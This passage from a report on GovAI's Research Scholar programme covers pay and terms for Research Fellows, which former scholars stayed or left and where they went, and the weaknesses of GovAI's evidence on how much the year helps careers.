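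Michael's report on data centres has no such ambiguity, and Heide's forum might never have existed if he had been expected to spend the year on a team's papers. But independent scholars have to find their own question, and often their own audience, within 12 months. If a project fails in the spring, there may be too little time for another. Applicants who already know they want to work on a particular topic, such as safety frameworks, have less need for the freedom to explore. They might do better to ask, before accepting an offer, whether they could join the relevant team from the start.

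## What follows the year, and what the evidence shows

GovAI doesn't renew the scholar contract, so every scholar needs another role after 12 months. Several have stayed as Research Fellows, and others have gone to governments, think tanks and technology companies. It is much harder to tell how many would have reached similar positions without the year at GovAI.

### The Research Fellow post

| | Research Scholar | Research Fellow |
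|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 months | Two years |
| Renewal | No | Possible |
| Experience | Some expertise and some familiarity with AI governance | Established expertise, typically with several years of research or policy work |
| Purpose | To develop the scholar's career | To produce research that informs decisions in government and industry |
| Duties | Largely up to the scholar | Help drive GovAI's core research and supervise junior researchers |

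In its report on 2025, GovAI describes Research Fellow posts as "more permanent". They are more permanent than the Research Scholar position, but still fixed-term. A Scholar who moves straight into a Fellow post can count on three years in total across the two, and staying longer depends on GovAI renewing the contract. GovAI doesn't say in its listings how often it renews them.

In its 2026 listing, GovAI gives typical Research Fellow pay as £84,000–103,500 in London and $134,500–170,000 in Washington. Both ranges start much higher than the scholar ranges do, probably because GovAI doesn't hire beginners as Research Fellows. But the ranges overlap, so an experienced scholar who becomes a Research Fellow might get only a small rise.

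A bigger change for many scholars would be losing some freedom. When GovAI was hiring for its Oxford office, it told applicants that Research Fellows would spend the "substantial majority" of their time on projects of their own choosing. By July 2025, it expected Research Fellows to help drive its core research priorities, though they still had considerable autonomy in selecting projects. They work under a Senior Research Fellow or a member of the leadership team, and they supervise people such as Seasonal Fellows.

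GovAI has also changed its application for Research Fellows. In July 2025 it asked applicants to explain how the job would help them have a large impact, nearly the same question it asks scholars. In 2026 it asked for a compelling research proposal instead. A scholar who hopes to stay therefore has good reason to spend part of the year working out what to study for the next two years. This could be harder for someone who has been on a full-time secondment or organising events, though GovAI encourages people with strong applied experience to apply.

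### Scholars who stayed

Lennart Heim is the earliest known case. He had limited experience when he joined GovAI, where he went from Seasonal Fellow to scholar to staff researcher before leaving to lead a technical governance workstream at RAND. GovAI called him "in many ways an advertisement for our talent development efforts". He is now also a professor at RAND's graduate school and an Adjunct Fellow at GovAI.

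In 2025 GovAI offered Research Fellow posts to three former scholars, Matthew van der Merwe, Sophie Williams and John Halstead. All three were on staff in November 2026. Halstead has risen the furthest. He was a scholar in May 2024, and by early 2026 he had taken over the Threat Modelling Team from Luca Righetti, who was moving to more hands-on biosecurity work. By late November, GovAI listed him as Director of Research. He started with more training and experience than Heim, including a doctorate and research jobs at other non-profits.

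Alan Chan, another of the May 2024 scholars, is now a Senior Research Fellow. GovAI doesn't give the date of his move. He isn't among the three people it named in its report on 2025, so he may well have joined the permanent team in the second half of 2024.

The most recent case is Zaheed Kara, who has also held all three of GovAI's research positions, but with a long gap after the first. According to the OECD's biographical page, *Zaheed Kara*, he was a Winter Fellow (one of the Seasonal Fellows) before working for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. He then joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, and returned to GovAI as a scholar in late 2025. He had probably only just become a Research Fellow in November 2026, since one copy of the staff page from about that time still lists him as a scholar.

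The late November page lists four Research Fellows, of whom at least three (Kara, van der Merwe and Williams) used to be scholars, so the scholar year is a common way into the job. But the same page lists 14 Research Scholars, and there won't be room for most of them as fellows unless GovAI grows quickly. GovAI counted 17 people on its research team at the end of 2025, and at the start of 2026 it hoped to expand the team by 25–50% during the year, or roughly four to eight people.

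#### What share of scholars stay

GovAI made three offers in 2025 and supported 15 scholars that year, but these figures describe different groups, so they don't show that one in five scholars stays. The offers went to former scholars, and Halstead had started by May 2024. Eleven of the 15 were new in 2025, and hardly any of them could have completed a 12-month term by December. GovAI also doesn't say how many scholars wanted to stay, or whether anyone turned down an offer.

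Following a fixed group gives a better idea of how many scholars stay. Of the nine scholars GovAI listed in May 2024, two (Chan and Halstead) were on its staff two and a half years later. Of the 11 who joined in 2025, only Kara had become a Research Fellow by late November 2026, while Rebecca Hersman and Bhuvana Sudarshan still held visiting posts. These counts suggest that most scholars leave, but they omit van der Merwe and Williams, who are on neither list, and don't show who stayed for a while before leaving, as Heim did. Some who left may never have wanted to stay, since a year at GovAI can be good preparation for a job in government.

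### Where other scholars went

GovAI's annual reports name a few destinations each year.

| Scholars | Destinations GovAI reported | People who can be identified |
|---|---|---|
| First cohort, by spring 2024 | Demos, RAND, a new organisation for dialogues between US and Chinese researchers | Lennart Heim (RAND), Fynn Heide (the new organisation) |
| Leaving in 2024 | EU AI Office, Demos, Google DeepMind | None |
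| Leaving in 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Microsoft | Claire Dennis (Microsoft) |

Four of the nine entries are think tanks: RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Demos, which appears twice. Two are public bodies, two are technology companies and one is an organisation that a scholar founded. Both mentions of Demos could refer to the same person, because GovAI names organisations rather than people here. Someone who moved to Demos early in 2024 would fit both GovAI's spring 2024 account of the first cohort and its summary of that year.

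Dennis can be identified from *Alumni outcomes*, a page by ERA, another fellowship programme she had attended. It lists her as working on AI governance at Microsoft. The same page lists Tom Reed, one of GovAI's 2025 scholars, at the UK AI Security Institute. He may have gone there after leaving GovAI in 2026, but the page gives no date for the job. The page is also partly out of date, since its main alumni list still has Dennis at GovAI.

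GovAI's staff page lists two more former scholars because it includes outside affiliates. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 report on open-sourcing, is a senior policy adviser at the Tony Blair Institute. Amelia Michael, who compared the costs of data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, now studies robotics policy at the Center for Technology and Statecraft.

Some former scholars keep a formal link with GovAI, and it has been trying to do more for all its alumni. One reason is that people who answered its 2024 alumni survey said the professional contacts they had made through GovAI contributed a lot to their later careers. GovAI held its first reunion in 2025 and planned others for 2026. It has since filled a new post, Head of Community and Partnerships, whose duties were to include expanding its work with alumni.

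The published destinations are examples of what is possible after the year, but readers can't tell from them how typical they are. GovAI names three organisations where scholars found "exciting roles", from a programme that supported 14 people in 2024 and 15 in 2025. A scholar who spent six months looking for work, or who left the field, would not appear in such a summary, though there may not have been many of them. Annual reports are partly written for donors, and most organisations would pick their best examples.

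The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford that has since closed, gave a fuller account when the first people left its own Research Scholars Programme. In *Next steps for departing research scholars*, FHI announced that ten were leaving. Eight were happy for it to mention their plans, and two were not yet ready to make theirs public. One was going to a think tank in Washington, another was taking up a postdoctoral fellowship in Oxford, and a third was continuing to help lead FHI's biotechnology research. Readers could see how many people the examples came from. GovAI could do the same without naming anyone, for instance by reporting how many scholars had a job in AI governance six months after leaving.

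### How much the year helps

The figures GovAI has published on the benefits of its training all concern Seasonal Fellows. In its 2024 alumni survey, the average respondent estimated that the three-month programme had accelerated their career by one year and increased their impact by 50%. In its report on 2025, GovAI wrote that about 60% of former Seasonal Fellows hold a longer-term job in the field one year after finishing. The rest are mainly in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields.

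Neither figure can be applied directly to scholars. Scholars might gain more because they stay four times as long, or less because many already have contacts and experience. The 60% figure would also be less impressive for scholars, who are usually further along in their careers when they start.

Even for Seasonal Fellows, the survey is weak evidence of the size of the effect. Respondents have to imagine how their career would have gone without the programme to say that it saved them a year, and they may be generous to an organisation that paid them and introduced them to their colleagues. A 50% increase in impact is even harder to interpret, since impact has no agreed unit. One person might think of policy papers and another of their chance of preventing a disaster. GovAI doesn't report how many people replied or what share of alumni they were. If those with good jobs were more likely to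 answer, the average would be too high.

An analysis of alumni of MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers, is more open about these problems. It reports that 123 people answered a 2025 survey, and warns that those who chose to respond were mostly engaged or successful alumni. It also treats their views on what MATS did for them as subjective opinions rather than a controlled estimate. The same caution applies to GovAI's survey.

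The 60% figure is more solid because it counts jobs, which are easier to check than impact. It may be a little strict, since GovAI counts AI safety work outside governance as another field. But GovAI doesn't say which cohorts the figure covers, and it can't show how many of these people would have found such jobs anyway.

#### Who gets the credit

Dennis's career shows how hard it is to assign credit for a scholar's later job. She attended ERA's fellowship in 2023, after a master's degree at Princeton. She was a GovAI scholar by May 2024, and then went to Microsoft. ERA reports that she calls its fellowship a turning point in her career, while GovAI lists Microsoft among the places its scholars went. Both programmes may have helped her, but if each counts her job as a success, a donor adding up their results will count it twice.

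Such overlaps are fairly common. *Where do AI safety fellows go* analysed more than 600 profiles of participants and alumni from nine programmes, including GovAI's. Over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. Among ERA's fellows, 29.8% had done another fellowship before or after. The study is about fellowships, so it probably offers little direct evidence about GovAI's scholars, but several of them have followed similar routes.

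Kara's case raises a related difficulty, because he was already leading work on safety frameworks at the Frontier Model Forum before he studied them as a scholar. According to GovAI's page, *Zaheed Kara*, he had also been a policy analyst in the Canadian government. GovAI selects people with impressive records, and such people tend to do well wherever they go.

The evidence is better where the year produced work that led to the next step. Heide helped to start the dialogues on AI safety and then co-founded the organisation that runs them. Halstead studied the misuse of AI as a scholar and later led GovAI's research on the subject. Heim's work on computing power at GovAI, some of it done after his scholar year, was close to what RAND hired him to lead. The time at GovAI plausibly mattered in each case, because it gave the person something specific to build on. But these are three of the programme's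 best-known successes, so they can't show how much an average scholar gains.

A fairer test would compare scholars with applicants who narrowly missed out at the final interviews. The two groups would have similar records and ambitions, so a difference in their later careers would be easier to attribute to the year. GovAI is well placed to try this because it knows who its finalists were and has built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, which it plans to use to improve outreach, selection and career support. It would need unsuccessful finalists' permission to follow their careers, and some would have joined similar programmes elsewhere, which would make the comparison less clear.

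Small numbers would be the main obstacle. Suppose that 60% of scholars and 40% of the finalists who missed out had long-term jobs in AI governance two years later. With 11 people in each group, about the size of the 2025 intake, the difference would be about two people, which could easily be luck. GovAI would need about five years of intakes of that size to begin to distinguish a gap that large from chance.
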